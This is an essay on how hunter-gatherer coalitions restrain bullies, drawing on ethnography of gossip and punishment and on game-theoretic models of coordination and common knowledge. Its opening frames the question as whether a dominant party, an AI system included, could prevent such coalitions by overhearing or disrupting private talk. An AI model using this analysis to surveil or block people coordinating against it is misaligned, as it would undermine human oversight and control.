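# Language, gossip and private planning in coalitions against a bully, and whether a dominant party could prevent them

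## Bullies, coalitions and the claim that talk makes the difference

A leveling coalition is a group of individually weaker people who act together to restrain, expel or kill someone who tries to dominate them, typically a bully, meaning a group member who uses force or threats to do so. Ethnographers have described such coalitions on several continents, most fully among hunter-gatherers who live in mobile bands of a few dozen people and give no leader the right to command. Several anthropologists argue that language makes these coalitions possible, because people can discuss the bully's conduct and plan a response without him. If they are right, a dominant party (whoever such a coalition would restrain, whether a camp bully, a ruler or an AI system) might protect itself by listening to these conversations or interfering with them.

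### A killing, and what had to come before it

In the Arctic, where a person living alone would almost certainly die, men who had committed murder or stolen another man's wife sometimes fled and founded small colonies together. Peter Freuchen, an anthropologist who married an Inuit woman, knew some of the men in one such colony. *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 1999) retells his story of its tyrant, who took another colonist's wife and then taunted the husband. Later he took a second man's wife and forbade the husband even to speak to her. Eventually one of the husbands and another man killed him.

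Boehm does not record what the two killers said to each other. But several conditions had to hold before they could act, and the same conditions apply whenever weaker people try to stop a stronger one.

1. People have to learn what the bully did. In a tiny colony nobody could miss the loss of a wife. Members of a band that scatters to forage see much less of each other, and there a victim may have to tell the rest.
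2. Each person has to learn what the others think of it, and whether they see an outrage or somebody else's quarrel.
3. They have to agree on a response, which includes settling who will carry it out.
4. Each has to feel assured that the others will act, because a man who attacks a bully and finds himself alone may well die. In its most demanding form this calls for common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.
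5. They have to act before the bully can respond, either by striking first or by calling in allies.

People sometimes go ahead with parts of this missing. Boehm also mentions a case from Richard Lee's fieldwork, of a !Kung man in the Kalahari who had killed repeatedly and intimidated those around him. His executioners improvised the killing in broad daylight, so inefficiently that other people became casualties too. This is only one case, but it suggests that a group can kill a dangerous man without much of a plan, though with more harm to other people.

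Richard Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, distinguishes reactive aggression, an immediate response to provocation, from proactive aggression, which is planned toward a goal, and he attributes a distinct neurobiology to each. A husband who discovers his wife with a lover and kills him in a rage is reactively aggressive, while two men who wait until a tyrant is off his guard are proactively aggressive. Bystanders can join a fight that has already begun without prior agreement, because the bully's attack sets the time and the target. In a planned attack, the attackers must agree on both beforehand.

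### Equality as something people enforce

*Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993) treats egalitarian societies as cases of followers dominating their leaders. In what Boehm calls a reverse dominance hierarchy, the united rank and file dominate any would-be dominator. His premise is that people incline toward rank much as chimpanzees and gorillas do. Most would like to dominate but dislike being dominated, so they settle for an arrangement in which nobody outside the family gives orders. They have to maintain it constantly because the ambition to dominate never goes away.

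Boehm's theory answers a puzzle that the anthropologist Bruce Knauft had posed. Hierarchy follows a U-shaped history, since great apes live in hierarchies, mobile foragers mostly do not, and the chiefdoms and states of the last five thousand years do again. Boehm argues that human political dispositions need not have changed in either transition. The weak dominate as a coalition in a band but have lost that power in a kingdom. Other researchers found "hierarchy" a strange word for the coalition's dominance, and some prefer the term "counterdominance".

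Anthropologists disagree about how common egalitarianism is among foragers and how far back it goes, because some sedentary foragers, such as the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest Coast, were clearly hierarchical, and no one observed the politics of a Pleistocene band. The argument here is about how leveling coalitions work where they exist.

### The ladder of sanctions

Most leveling stops far short of killing. Boehm ranks the sanctions he found by severity, from criticism, ridicule and disobedience, through ostracism, expulsion and deposing or deserting a leader, to execution. More severe sanctions generally need more agreement beforehand, and the target can safely know less about them.

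Ridicule needs hardly any preparation. When a !Kung hunter has killed a large animal, the people who go with him to carry it home complain loudly that he has dragged them all that way for a pile of bones. They mean him to hear it, and a !Kung healer explained to Lee that they do this because a boastful man will someday kill somebody. The Hadza of Tanzania simply let a would-be chief see that they found his attempts to make them work for him funny.

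Disobedience can spread by example. The anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with a small band of Utku Inuit in northern Canada, where a forceful man named Inuttiaq led the Christian services and tried to make the congregation stand at certain points. People obeyed at first, but more and more ignored him, until they were the majority and he gave up. Boehm mentions no plotting, and none seems to have been needed, because everyone in the room could see how many others had stopped obeying.

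A group that ostracizes someone starts to keep things from that person. Briggs found this out when the Utku ostracized her. They had tolerated her displays of temper for more than a year, but then she argued angrily with some visiting sportsmen over the band's last usable canoe. People stayed cordial when she approached them, but they visited her less often and only briefly. She happened to read a letter in transit and learned from it that the band had had enough of her scolding and wished she would leave. This lasted about three months. Ostracism depends on near-unanimity, since a few loyal friends would spare the target most of the hurt. In this case the band had reached its judgment well before Briggs knew there was one.

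A group can desert a man it would rather not confront, as the Batek of Malaysia did with men who were too belligerent. Expulsion takes more courage, and execution takes the most coordination. According to Boehm, the whole band decides on the killing and often gives the task to one of the target's close kinsmen, so that no relative is obliged to avenge him. The Iliaura of Australia instead handed a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to a vengeance party from another group, the Arunta, which required an understanding with outsiders about one of their own members. A Hadza man who fears another can shoot him from ambush or in his sleep. All these methods work badly if the target knows what is coming.

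A group does not always try milder sanctions before severe ones. If people fear a man enough, they cannot start with criticism, because whoever criticises him first may be risking his life. They then have to choose between killing him and putting up with him. Early Scandinavian explorers reported a physically powerful shaman in Greenland who had killed repeatedly and whose neighbours merely treated him with great respect. Boehm suspects that somebody eventually dealt with him, but the reports don't extend that far. His neighbours had as much language as anyone else, so talk alone is not enough to produce a leveling coalition.

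In *The moral consequences of social selection*, Boehm (2014) surveyed 50 foraging societies of the type he considers likely to have predominated in the late Pleistocene. He found 45 reports of capital punishment, from 24 of the societies. Of these reports, 21 concern people who intimidated the group: 11 through malicious sorcery, 5 through repeated murder, 3 by acting as tyrants in some other way and 2 through psychotic aggression. Boehm concludes that bullying is the main capital crime among foragers.

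The sorcery cases may not all involve bullies. Netsilik Inuit told one ethnographer that a shaman who desired a woman was likely to threaten her with illness, which is bullying by any standard. But neighbours can also blame sorcery on a person who has threatened no one. In his 1999 book, Boehm himself hesitated to count the killing of witches as leveling, because people do not usually explain it in political terms. Without the eleven sorcery reports, ten remain. Boehm also warned in the book that he had looked for rich descriptions wherever he could find them rather than drawing a statistical sample, that many accounts of executions probably came from oral tradition, and that colonial rule may have suppressed the practice before anthropologists arrived. The record is good enough to establish that people in widely separated places have killed their bullies by agreement, but not how often they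 did so or how often they tried and failed.

### The claim in three strengths

*Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* (Boehm, 2000) argues that gossip, which is talk that evaluates someone who is absent, lets group members reach a negative consensus about a dangerous person "privately and safely", and that language lets them conspire and ambush even the most fearsome dominator. Boehm writes that language "probably was important" to the establishment of egalitarian orders but "definitely was critical" to moral communities, by which he means groups that share a view of what counts as misconduct and punish it together.

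Boehm argues in the book chapter *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* that language is critical because people need it to agree on standards of behaviour and to report offences that no one else saw. He thinks the second need is perhaps the greater, because foragers spend much of their time in small parties, where the victim can easily be the only witness to a predatory act. He adds that a group has to be close to unanimous before it moves against someone, because if a bare majority attacks and the man's supporters defend him, the fight may do more damage than the original offence. Hunting weapons also matter in his account, since they allow a weaker man to kill a stronger one from a distance. Boehm proposes that language and weapons together made a planned rebellion relatively safe for the rebels. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human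 self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, emphasises language, arguing that only humans have enough of it to plan executions that are easy and safe for the killers.

These statements do not all make the same claim. The mildest reading is that language helps coalitions form more often, choose their targets better or suffer fewer losses. This is hard to deny, and it allows for many coalitions that manage without speech.

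A bolder reading is that language is necessary for any coalition against a bully. Boehm's own evidence counts against this. At the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta, an alpha male chimpanzee was chasing a sexual rival, apparently to injure him, when the females of the group began to give hostile, defiant barks. The barking grew louder and more unanimous until they all seemed about to attack, and he stopped. Each female could hear how many others were angry without any need for language. However, this coalition was reactive. It formed in front of its target, in response to what he was doing at that moment. The example is therefore compatible with narrower claims that language is necessary for lasting, shared standards of conduct (Boehm's version) or for planned killing at low risk (Wrangham's).

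The strongest version of the claim is that the language must be *private*, so people who can talk only where the dominant party will hear them cannot combine against him. Boehm's phrase about safety suggests this, as does Wrangham's working assumption that subordinates always gain from killing a selfish alpha if they can do it with little loss to themselves and so far ahead of any provocation that he cannot gather a coalition of his own. Wrangham concedes that nobody appears to have formally modelled when this holds. The privacy claim looks false as a general rule about leveling, because foragers often ridicule and disobey people to their faces. But a boastful hunter will not kill someone for laughing at him, and privacy becomes a plausible requirement when the target is willing and able to punish the first person who objects.

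If language merely helps coalitions form, a dominant party who overhears every conversation makes coalitions against him rarer and more difficult, but he should still expect to face one occasionally. If private language is necessary, overhearing everything may be enough to keep him safe, provided he can act on what he hears.

The answer could also vary among the five steps. No one has to be told about a beating that the whole camp watched, but an assault out in the bush stays unknown until the victim speaks. People can become confident that others will act by looking around a room, as they seem to have done in Inuttiaq's congregation. Choosing which kinsman will do the killing seems much harder without words. Privacy can matter from the first conversation about the bully, long before there is an ambush to protect, because he can punish anyone he catches complaining.

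## Gossip: how a group comes to share a judgment of one member

To form a coalition against a bully, people first need to know what he has done and what others think of it, and they can learn both through gossip. Suppose a man threatens one neighbour over a share of meat, takes another's tools and beats a third while the two are out hunting. Each victim knows about only one incident and may put it down to bad temper or a private quarrel. Once they have talked, all three know that he generally treats people this way, and each has more reason to worry about what he will do next.

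Talk also lets people discover each other's attitudes gradually. Someone who remarks that the bully seemed angry yesterday can still explain the remark away. If the listener responds with a similar story, the speaker can say more, and if she defends the bully, he can drop the subject. People can therefore test a harsh judgment and hear objections to it before anyone proposes acting on it.

In *A Reputation-Centered Theory of Human Cooperation and Social Organization*, Takács (2022) describes reputations as evaluations that people make privately but shape together through discussion. Other animals also evaluate each other, for instance by watching fights for dominance, but without language they cannot describe a fight to those who missed it.

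Gossip is usually safer than confronting someone. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021) point out in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* that it still carries some risk, because the target may learn who spoke. A lazy hunter who finds out might end a friendship with the speaker, but a bully could do much more harm.

### What people said in 308 conversations

The anthropologist Polly Wiessner studied how foragers talk about people who misbehave in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005). The Ju/'hoansi are the Kalahari people whom Richard Lee called the !Kung. Wiessner used 308 conversations from her field notes. She recorded 152 of them over eight weeks in 1974, in four camps in northwest Botswana where people got at least 90% of their subsistence from hunting and gathering. She recorded the other 156 over six weeks in 1996 and 1997, in two permanent villages in northeast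 Namibia where foraging supplied about 30% and people relied largely on government rations, pensions, wages and craft sales.

In both periods she took notes in blocks of three or four hours, covering every conversation among more than three people, however trivial. She left out the blocks in which people were drunk. She recorded who began any praise or criticism, whom it was about, who joined in and what came of it over the following days, weeks or months. Her percentages describe these camps but don't support fine statistical comparisons, because she had collected the notes for other purposes, had not sampled at random, and a single offence could set off several conversations. People criticised each other in very similar ways in the two periods, although the offences had changed.

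Criticism occurred in 171 of the conversations (56%) and praise in 22 (7%). People praised generosity only once. Wiessner explains that praise threatens equality, because even a word of thanks implies that the giver has done more than daily routine requires and that the receiver owes something.

The critics raised 235 issues, because one conversation could cover several. Coalitions, which Wiessner defines as three or more people who criticise someone jointly, dealt with 182 of these (77%), and individuals dealt with the rest. The split depended strongly on the offence. Coalitions handled all 29 complaints about "big-shot" behaviour, or acting as if one stood above the others, and 21 of the 27 about troublemaking, which included aggression and malicious gossip. But they took up only 12 of the 43 complaints that a relative had neglected an obligation. People told Wiessner that they hesitated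 to join complaints about neglect because they "do not know their hearts", meaning that they could not tell why the relative had failed to give. When they did join in, it was usually on behalf of old or disabled people too weak to make their own demands heard.

Everyone present joined in only 43 of the 128 cases of group criticism. Those who did not join in sat quietly or talked about something else, and Wiessner never saw anyone punish them for it. The recognised owner of a camp's land, who was its most respected figure, stayed out of the criticism in 28 of the 45 conversations where he or she was present. Wiessner argues that people did not want complete consensus, because a target with a few friends left could remain comfortably in the camp, and losing a member hurts a small band. Boehm, by contrast, describes a group that needs near-unanimity before it moves against someone. The two accounts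 may apply to different sanctions, since 19 of the 43 unanimous cases involved harsh criticism intended to expel someone or depose a leader.

Wiessner followed each case to see how it turned out:

| Outcome | Individual complaints (43) | Coalition criticism (128) |
|---|---|---|
| Target heard it and made no visible response | 27 | 39 |
| Group opinion rallied against the target | 0 | 44 |
| Target corrected the behaviour or considered doing so | 4 | 18 |
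| Others told the critics to stop | 4 | 8 |
| Target defended himself or herself | 6 | 2 |
| Target left for days, weeks or months | 1 | 6 |
| Others refused to share or interact | 0 | 5 |
| Violence | 1 | 4 |
| Ostracism | 0 | 2 |

Individual complaints went without a visible response about twice as often as group criticism did. Groups and individuals complained about different things, however, so the number of critics may not explain the difference. Wiessner estimates that about a third of the complaints that got no visible response still led to some change later.

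Group criticism most often led to more agreement about the target, and much less often to visible reform. People teased two men who had repeatedly acted like big shots, and when the teasing failed, criticised them harshly over several days. One man's neighbours refused to share meat with him, and he left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and shared the meat widely.

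Shared disapproval could also last for months without leading to anything. In the late 1990s the owners of the land and some younger people in one village tried to depose an ageing leader who had grown self-centred. They discussed him freely, and much of their criticism concerned how much tea and sugar he secretly consumed. But they could not keep enough people angry at the same time. Whenever his reputation was about to reach a new low, he won people back by killing a large animal and distributing the meat, or by performing brilliantly for tourists. He died before they could depose him.

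### Whether the target could hear

Most of this talk was open criticism rather than gossip in the strict sense. The target was present or within earshot in 69% of the 171 cases. In another 21%, close relatives were there who would clearly pass the criticism on. The target was absent, with no such relative present, in only 10%. In the evenings, it was not unusual for one person to complain loudly enough to be heard at every hearth in the camp. This openness counts against the idea that weaker people can combine only in private, because they would then have held most of these conversations behind the target's back.

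The remaining 10% come closer to what Boehm and Wrangham describe. According to Wiessner, these conversations served to build a coalition that would punish the target later. Nobody had to arrange the targets' absence in the two most important coalitions of 1974, which formed against men who had led their groups off to distant summer lands and let others know that visitors were unwelcome. While the men were gone, their relatives at the main camp recited genealogies to show that they themselves had equal or better rights to that land. One of the leaders heard about the coalition, came back briefly and made a concession by inviting people to join him. The leak helped the coalition in this case, but a man inclined to violence might have attacked whoever had spoken first.

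The sample also favours open talk. Wiessner listened to groups of more than three, and two people who wanted to complain about a dangerous neighbour would probably not have started in a group that size. Women made all eight complaints about the sharing of meat while the men kept quiet, but she also learned that the men suggested in private that they would retaliate by withholding meat after their own kills. We cannot tell from her count how much else people said in pairs.

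More important, most of her targets were not very frightening. People the community considered weak criticised the strong to their faces, and the strong generally took mockery with good humour, kept silent or made amends. Five of the 171 cases ended in violence, and none caused serious injuries. People took precautions where they saw danger. Men joked about other men's sexual misconduct but left it to women to criticise them for it, because a confrontation between two men was more likely to turn violent. Most targets avoided arguing back for the same reason. Eight defended themselves, and four of those ended up in a fight.

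Wiessner lists several customs that kept criticism low-risk. One is that anyone can be criticised, which makes it hard for a despot to gain enough power to retaliate. The openness she recorded may therefore be partly a product of successful leveling. People can speak freely in front of the strong because earlier criticism has stopped anyone from becoming too strong to criticise. If that is right, her figures come from a group that already has its potential bullies under control, and we can learn little from them about how a group would get rid of an established one.

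Wiessner mentions a later development that supports the same conclusion. Between 1993 and 2003, amid rapid change and the arrival of alcohol, homicide among the Ju/'hoansi rose enormously and offenders faced few consequences. She thinks the burden of punishing people had become so great that hardly anyone would take it on, and the community was turning to government-supported councils of traditional leaders. She gives no figures for this, and many other things changed in those years. But people stopped restraining offenders even though they could still talk about them.

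### Reputation and punishment in 131 societies

Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), including Wrangham, conducted a much broader and coarser survey in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*. They searched one ethnographic document for each of 131 largely non-industrial societies, looking for evidence of punishment in five areas: adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of religious and food norms. They found physical punishment in 38% of the documents, material punishment such as fines in 35%, execution in 34%, and reputational punishment, which includes gossip, in 25%.

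Reputational punishment is surely more common than that. Garfield and colleagues expect ethnographers to under-report it, because people often share damaging information one to one and an outsider may never learn of it. Longer documents also yielded more evidence of every kind of punishment, so when a document doesn't mention one, the ethnographer may only have been writing about something else. In the whole sample, they found just one explicit statement that people did *not* use a given punishment.

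The researchers' model gave a 96% probability that reputational punishment was associated with egalitarian societies and a 91% probability that it was associated with the absence of food storage. They had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people in a hierarchy have more to lose from a bad name. The result would make sense if people rely more on talk where nobody has the authority to impose a fine.

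Execution was instead associated with stratified societies, with a probability of 87%. The executions of bullies that Boehm describes therefore cannot account for all the killings in this sample. The coding does not separate institutional punishment from punishment by individuals, so a chief having an adulterer put to death is counted the same as a band killing a tyrant. Bullying was not one of the five offences. The survey supports the link between equality and reputation, but it cannot show how often gossip leads to a coalition against a dominant man.

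### Gossip in cooperation games

Laboratory research on gossip mostly concerns free riders, people who benefit from cooperation without contributing. Participants play a game in which each does best by exploiting the others, and researchers measure whether they cooperate more when they can pass on information about each other.

The review *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* concludes that these experiments together suggest that gossip can promote cooperation, but that most of them did not test gossip from people with an incentive to lie. Some, including work by Junhui Wu and colleagues, examined only the threat of gossip. Others, including experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, let participants pass on information when they had no conflict of interest, and so no reason to lie. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* notes that most studies compared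 gossip with a situation in which players had no reputation at all, so the improvement might come from having any reputation system rather than from gossip in particular.

Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, gave people a reason to lie. In their experiment, 234 students in Budapest, each under the name of a moon, played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate. Each player earned 1,500 forints if both cooperated and 500 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 2,000, and the cooperator earned nothing.

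For five rounds the students could not communicate, and they cooperated 38.7% of the time. From the sixth round on, they could send each other a happy, neutral or sad face to describe a third player, and rate one another's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. The experimenters assigned each player five fixed rivals. Each point by which a player's average rating exceeded the rivals' average earned the player 20 forints in some sessions and 2 in others, and each point below it lost the same amount, so players could gain money by making a rival look bad.

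Cooperation jumped to 52.1% in the sixth round. The students made their choices in that round before anyone had sent a message, so the jump probably reflects what they expected others to say about them. Cooperation fell to 29.6% by the final round, even though the gossip continued. On average, it was higher in the sessions where reputation was worth more money (43.7% against 31.7%).

In recent modelling work, Wu and colleagues link the honesty of gossip to fitness interdependence, the degree to which one individual's success rises or falls with another's. A speaker who does well when the listener does well has reason to warn the listener truthfully, while one who gains from the target's downfall has reason to lie. Members of a leveling coalition have some reason to be honest with each other, because people threatened by the same man share an interest in knowing how dangerous he is. But a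 member who also wants his wife or his hunting ground gains from exaggerating the danger.

These games leave out some of the ways a bully differs from a free rider. In the Budapest experiment, the worst a player could do to someone suspected of spreading bad reports was to defect against them or give them a low rating. Each player also decided alone how to treat a partner with a bad reputation, and risked little by being the only one who refused to cooperate. Somebody who defies a bully needs to know that others will do the same. The experiments are evidence about how information spreads and how people judge it, but they provide little evidence on whether anybody dares to act on a shared judgment.

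### When the gossip is wrong

A group can also unite against an innocent person. In one case that people were still discussing in 1974, Wiessner's informants believed that one of the best hunters in the area had committed incest. When his daughter died suddenly of a lump on her back, they took it as further proof. After extensive slander he went into exile in the nearby hills with his family, although close kin continued to visit and live with him. By 1996 he was again a respected member of the community. The accusation may have been true, but the girl's death was no evidence for it, and the number of people who believed it added no support because they were all drawing the same conclusion from the same event.

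In her 2005 article, Wiessner reports that the Ju/'hoansi attributed 6% of all criticisms to pure jealousy. These were false accusations of greed or big-shot behaviour against people who owned enviable things, and the others eventually told each accuser to be quiet. In 2020, in *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, Wiessner wrote that Ju/'hoansi gossip had changed behaviour only to a limited extent, perhaps because "some 30%" of it was "seeded by competition and jealousy", and cited the 2005 article for this.

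The second figure should be larger because it covers competition as well as jealousy, but the two are still hard to reconcile. The 2005 counts include 15 issues of jealousy over possessions and 22 of land or politics, which together make 16% of the 235. Adding all 29 complaints about big shots brings the total to 28%, close to the later figure, but in the earlier article she treated most such complaints as legitimate responses to real offences. The 6% is better documented, because she defined and counted that category, but it leaves out people who had mixed motives or hid their jealousy well. Neither figure is a rate of false gossip, since a jealous neighbour may be telling the truth and a well-meaning one may be mistaken.

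Listeners have ways to protect themselves against false gossip. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* cites evidence from Hess and Hagen that people give more credit to gossip from several independent sources and consider the speaker's relationship with the target. Independence matters because three people who each describe their own beating provide three pieces of evidence, while two people repeating a third person's account add nothing to it. In a camp of 20 to 40 people who talk every evening, listeners may soon find it hard to tell which accounts are independent.

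Samu and Takács found that players sent more negative reports about their rivals, other things being equal. In some sessions they tested a simple form of checking, in which the receiver of a message could ask another player for a second report on the same person. This removed the detectable bias against rivals when little money depended on reputation, but not when more money did. Cooperation averaged 30.9% in the sessions with checking, against 41.8% where players used the second message to report on someone new. Average trust ratings were also lower, at 37.5 against 47.9. This may be because a player who uses a message to check one report learns nothing about anybody else. Checking therefore seems to work least well when people have the most to gain by lying, as with an accusation that could lead to a killing.

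The experiment also gave the accused no chance to answer, which is the simplest check on a false accusation. Most Ju/'hoansi critics spoke where the target, the target's relatives or uninvolved neighbours could hear them, so somebody was there to object when a complaint was unfair. People who meet secretly to discuss a bully are safer from him, but a liar among them is also less likely to be contradicted. They can make up for some of this by asking several victims separately, although each additional person they ask might tell him. A dominant party can also plant false stories, which is a different problem from the ordinary errors and grudges of neighbours.

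### Punishing an offender or repairing a relationship

Some anthropologists doubt that groups in small-scale societies punish people for breaking shared rules as often as Boehm's account suggests. Fitouchi and Singh (2023), in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, propose that punishment mostly serves to repair the relationship between an offender and a victim. If one man steals another's pig, the victim has reason to stop cooperating with him and take revenge, and the thief's kin may then strike back. A payment that covers the loss and adds a penalty can satisfy the victim without driving the thief away. On this view, other people step in mainly to calm the two men, because a feud would hurt everyone.

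To test this, they coded 97 transgressions from ethnographic reports on the Kiowa, mounted foragers of North America, analysed 302 among Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia, and reviewed the procedures of Nuer pastoralists in South Sudan. Punishment by third parties was rare. They found some among the Kiowa, where it followed 6.6% of offences. Wiessner reached a similar conclusion about the Enga, a farming people of Papua New Guinea. In 333 cases before village courts, attended by 30 to 200 or more people, both sides told their stories. Third parties rarely punished anyone, and many helped wrongdoers pay compensation.

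If people usually deal with offences this way, most talk about an offender prepares for a settlement, which cannot be kept secret from the offender, who has to agree to it. That would help to explain why the Ju/'hoansi so often complained within the target's hearing. They too generally wanted to correct the person's behaviour without losing a member of the group.

The objection is weaker against the Ju/'hoansi study than against the general theory. Wiessner considered whether her 171 cases were really quarrels between two people, and found that this could explain 43 of them. In the other 128, a group had taken up the matter.

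It is even weaker for bullies. If a man terrorises a whole camp, hardly anyone in it is a third party. Fitouchi and Singh acknowledge this distinction when they describe Boehm and Wrangham's view that each member of the group has an immediate personal interest in stopping the offender. Compensation also presupposes that the offender wants to restore the relationship, or at least that someone can make him pay. Wiessner writes that restorative justice is not effective for removing dangerous people, and the village courts she studied handle only lesser offences. She reports that in the past, an Enga man who was repeatedly dangerous became the responsibility of his immediate family, who sometimes hamstrung him so that he could not get about.

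## From shared grievance to joint action

A camp can agree that a man is dangerous and still leave him alone, as the Greenland shaman's neighbours seem to have done. People can learn from gossip what others think of a bully, but it is harder to learn whether enough of them would turn up to stop him.

The quorum is the smallest number of people who can act together against the dominant party and succeed, and it depends on who that party is. If fewer come forward, they reveal themselves as the bully's enemies while he is still strong enough to punish them.

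### Nine people and a quorum of five

In this hypothetical example, nine people live with a bully, and it takes five of them to stop him. If five or more act, each person who joins ends up 2 units better off than if she had stood aside. If fewer act, each person who joins ends up 6 units worse off, because the bully beats her for joining.

One of the nine is deciding whether to join. Joining benefits her only if at least four of the other eight join too. If the chance of that is q, her expected gain from joining rather than standing aside is 2q − 6(1 − q), which is positive only when q exceeds 6/(2 + 6), or 0.75. She should therefore stand aside even if she thinks success is somewhat more likely than failure.

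Suppose each of the others joins independently with probability 0.5. The chance that at least four join is then 0.64, so she stays at home. If each joins with probability 0.6, the chance is 0.83, so she goes. She breaks even when each joins with probability just under 0.56.

All nine are in the same position, so their guesses about each other tend to come true. If everyone thinks a neighbour will join with probability 0.5, nobody joins, but if everyone puts it at 0.6, all nine do. They hate the bully equally in both cases, so someone who heard only their complaints could not tell which would happen.

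The size of the quorum matters at least as much. Hunting weapons, which Boehm emphasised, may allow fewer people to do the job. This is how the chance of success looks to the woman who is deciding, if she joins:

| People needed to stop the bully | Each of the others joins with probability 0.5 | Each of the others joins with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

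A single conversation can also change her decision. If she is certain that one neighbour will join, she needs only three of the remaining seven, and even if each has only a 0.5 probability of joining, the chance of getting three or more is 0.77. The neighbour can reason the same way about her, so two people who trust each other completely have just enough reason to attack. But if the other seven, who have had no such conversation, also put each person's chance of joining at 0.5, they will stay at home and the pair will face the bully alone. The pair therefore need to know what the others expect, as well as that everyone wants him gone.

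These payoffs leave out the free-rider problem. If everyone benefits equally once somebody has dealt with the bully, and attacking him is risky even when it works, each person would prefer to leave it to the others. Her joining would change the outcome only if exactly four others joined, since with fewer the attack would fail anyway and with more it would succeed without her. The chance of exactly four is 0.27 when each joins with probability 0.5 but 0.23 when each joins with probability 0.6, so greater confidence that the others will join can be a reason not to take part.

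De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, distinguish altruistic cooperation, where people benefit others at a cost to themselves, from mutualistic cooperation, where they benefit both themselves and others. The nine people face a mutualistic problem only if those who join get something that bystanders do not. A husband may get his wife back, and a man who fought may earn his neighbours' respect. Joining might also spare people the blame they fear for standing aside, although Wiessner never saw the Ju/'hoansi punish anyone for staying out of group criticism.

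### Messages and meetings

People who want to act together are in the strongest position if their agreement is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, constructed a case in which a few rounds of confirmation do not work as well.

His argument can be applied to a bully. Suppose a woman and her brother can overpower the bully tonight if he is away from his allies, but any attack will fail if he is with them. Only she camps close enough to see whether he is alone. If he is, she sends her brother a message, her brother confirms that he received it, she confirms his confirmation, and they continue until a message is lost, which happens to one in a hundred. (In the original game, computers send these messages automatically.) As before, anyone who joins gains 2 if the attack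 succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. The probabilities, taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, are 0.51 that the bully is with his allies and 0.49 that he is alone.

- If the brother hears nothing, either the bully has company (0.51) or the bully is alone and her message went astray (0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.005). He is 99% sure that the bully has company, so he stays at home.
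- If the sister has sent her first message and hears nothing back, either her message went astray or his reply did. It is slightly more likely to have been her message, because his reply could go astray only if hers had arrived. In that case he is staying at home. She therefore gives less than an even chance that he will come, needs 0.75, and stays at home too.
- If the brother has replied and hears nothing further, he has to consider that his reply never arrived. His sister would then be staying at home, so he does the same.

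The same reasoning applies to every later message. On average, the two send about a hundred messages before one is lost. By then both know that the bully is alone, and each knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers, but they still never attack.

Real siblings would probably go ahead after two or three messages. The argument requires each to be certain that the other reasons flawlessly, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Without that requirement, they can reasonably attack. The argument also depends on messages being confirmed. If the sister could send one message and her brother had no way to reply, they could sensibly agree beforehand that he would come whenever he received it, because she would be 99% sure that it had arrived. Rubinstein's result therefore shows that asking for more confirmation can create a new doubt each time, but not that people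 can never coordinate by message.

A go-between can help the siblings coordinate. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of one player informing the other, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. With the bully's payoffs, messages must fail less than a quarter of the time, so that each sibling who hears from the go-between can be more than 75% confident that the other has heard too. The siblings can do this without common knowledge in the strict sense, but they must both trust a third person who could betray them both.

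According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion also holds for groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. Those who met one evening may be unsure what people concluded on another. If everyone attends the same meeting, they hear the agreement and see each other hear it, so nobody has to wait for a final confirmation.

Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, asked which patterns of conversation are enough for people to act together. In his model, people tell their contacts whether they are willing to participate. He found that a network helps in exactly two ways, by informing later participants about earlier ones and by creating common knowledge among those who join at the same stage.

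An example shows why people at the same stage need common knowledge. Suppose four neighbours live at the corners of a square, and each is willing to attack a bully if at least two of the others do. Each talks only to the two people next to her, and nobody lies. Each then knows of two other willing people, which is as many as she needs. But the northern neighbour has not talked to the southern one, who might be unwilling. In that case the eastern neighbour would know of only one willing partner and would stay at home, so the northern neighbour cannot rely on her. The same reasoning applies to all four, so nobody attacks.

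Now suppose that three of them all talk to each other and the fourth talks to nobody. There are only three connections instead of four, but the three can attack because each knows that the other two are willing and that they know this about each other. Chwe likewise found that networks with far fewer links can sometimes be better for coordination.

Chwe also considered where to place the people most inclined to participate, whom he calls "insurgents". He found that spreading them widely can help, but spreading them too thinly can hurt. Among foragers, this might mean that bold people in different parties can each win over their companions, but a bold person who never meets another may not dare to begin.

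In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) tested whether people distinguish common knowledge from information that is merely shared. They ran four experiments with a total of 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, participants played a baker who could make hot dog buns, which was worthwhile only if a butcher made the hot dogs. The butcher would make them only if he knew the price was high enough.

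The researchers varied what the butcher and the baker knew about each other. Some bakers learned the price from a messenger who had not told the butcher. Others learned that the messenger had also told the butcher, but that the butcher did not know the baker had heard. In a third condition, the butcher knew that the baker would hear the price, but did not know that the baker would be aware of this. The last group heard the price over a public loudspeaker. The Association for Psychological Science reports that about 10% of bakers made buns when only they knew the price, and just under half did in the second and third conditions. The share was highest in the loudspeaker group.

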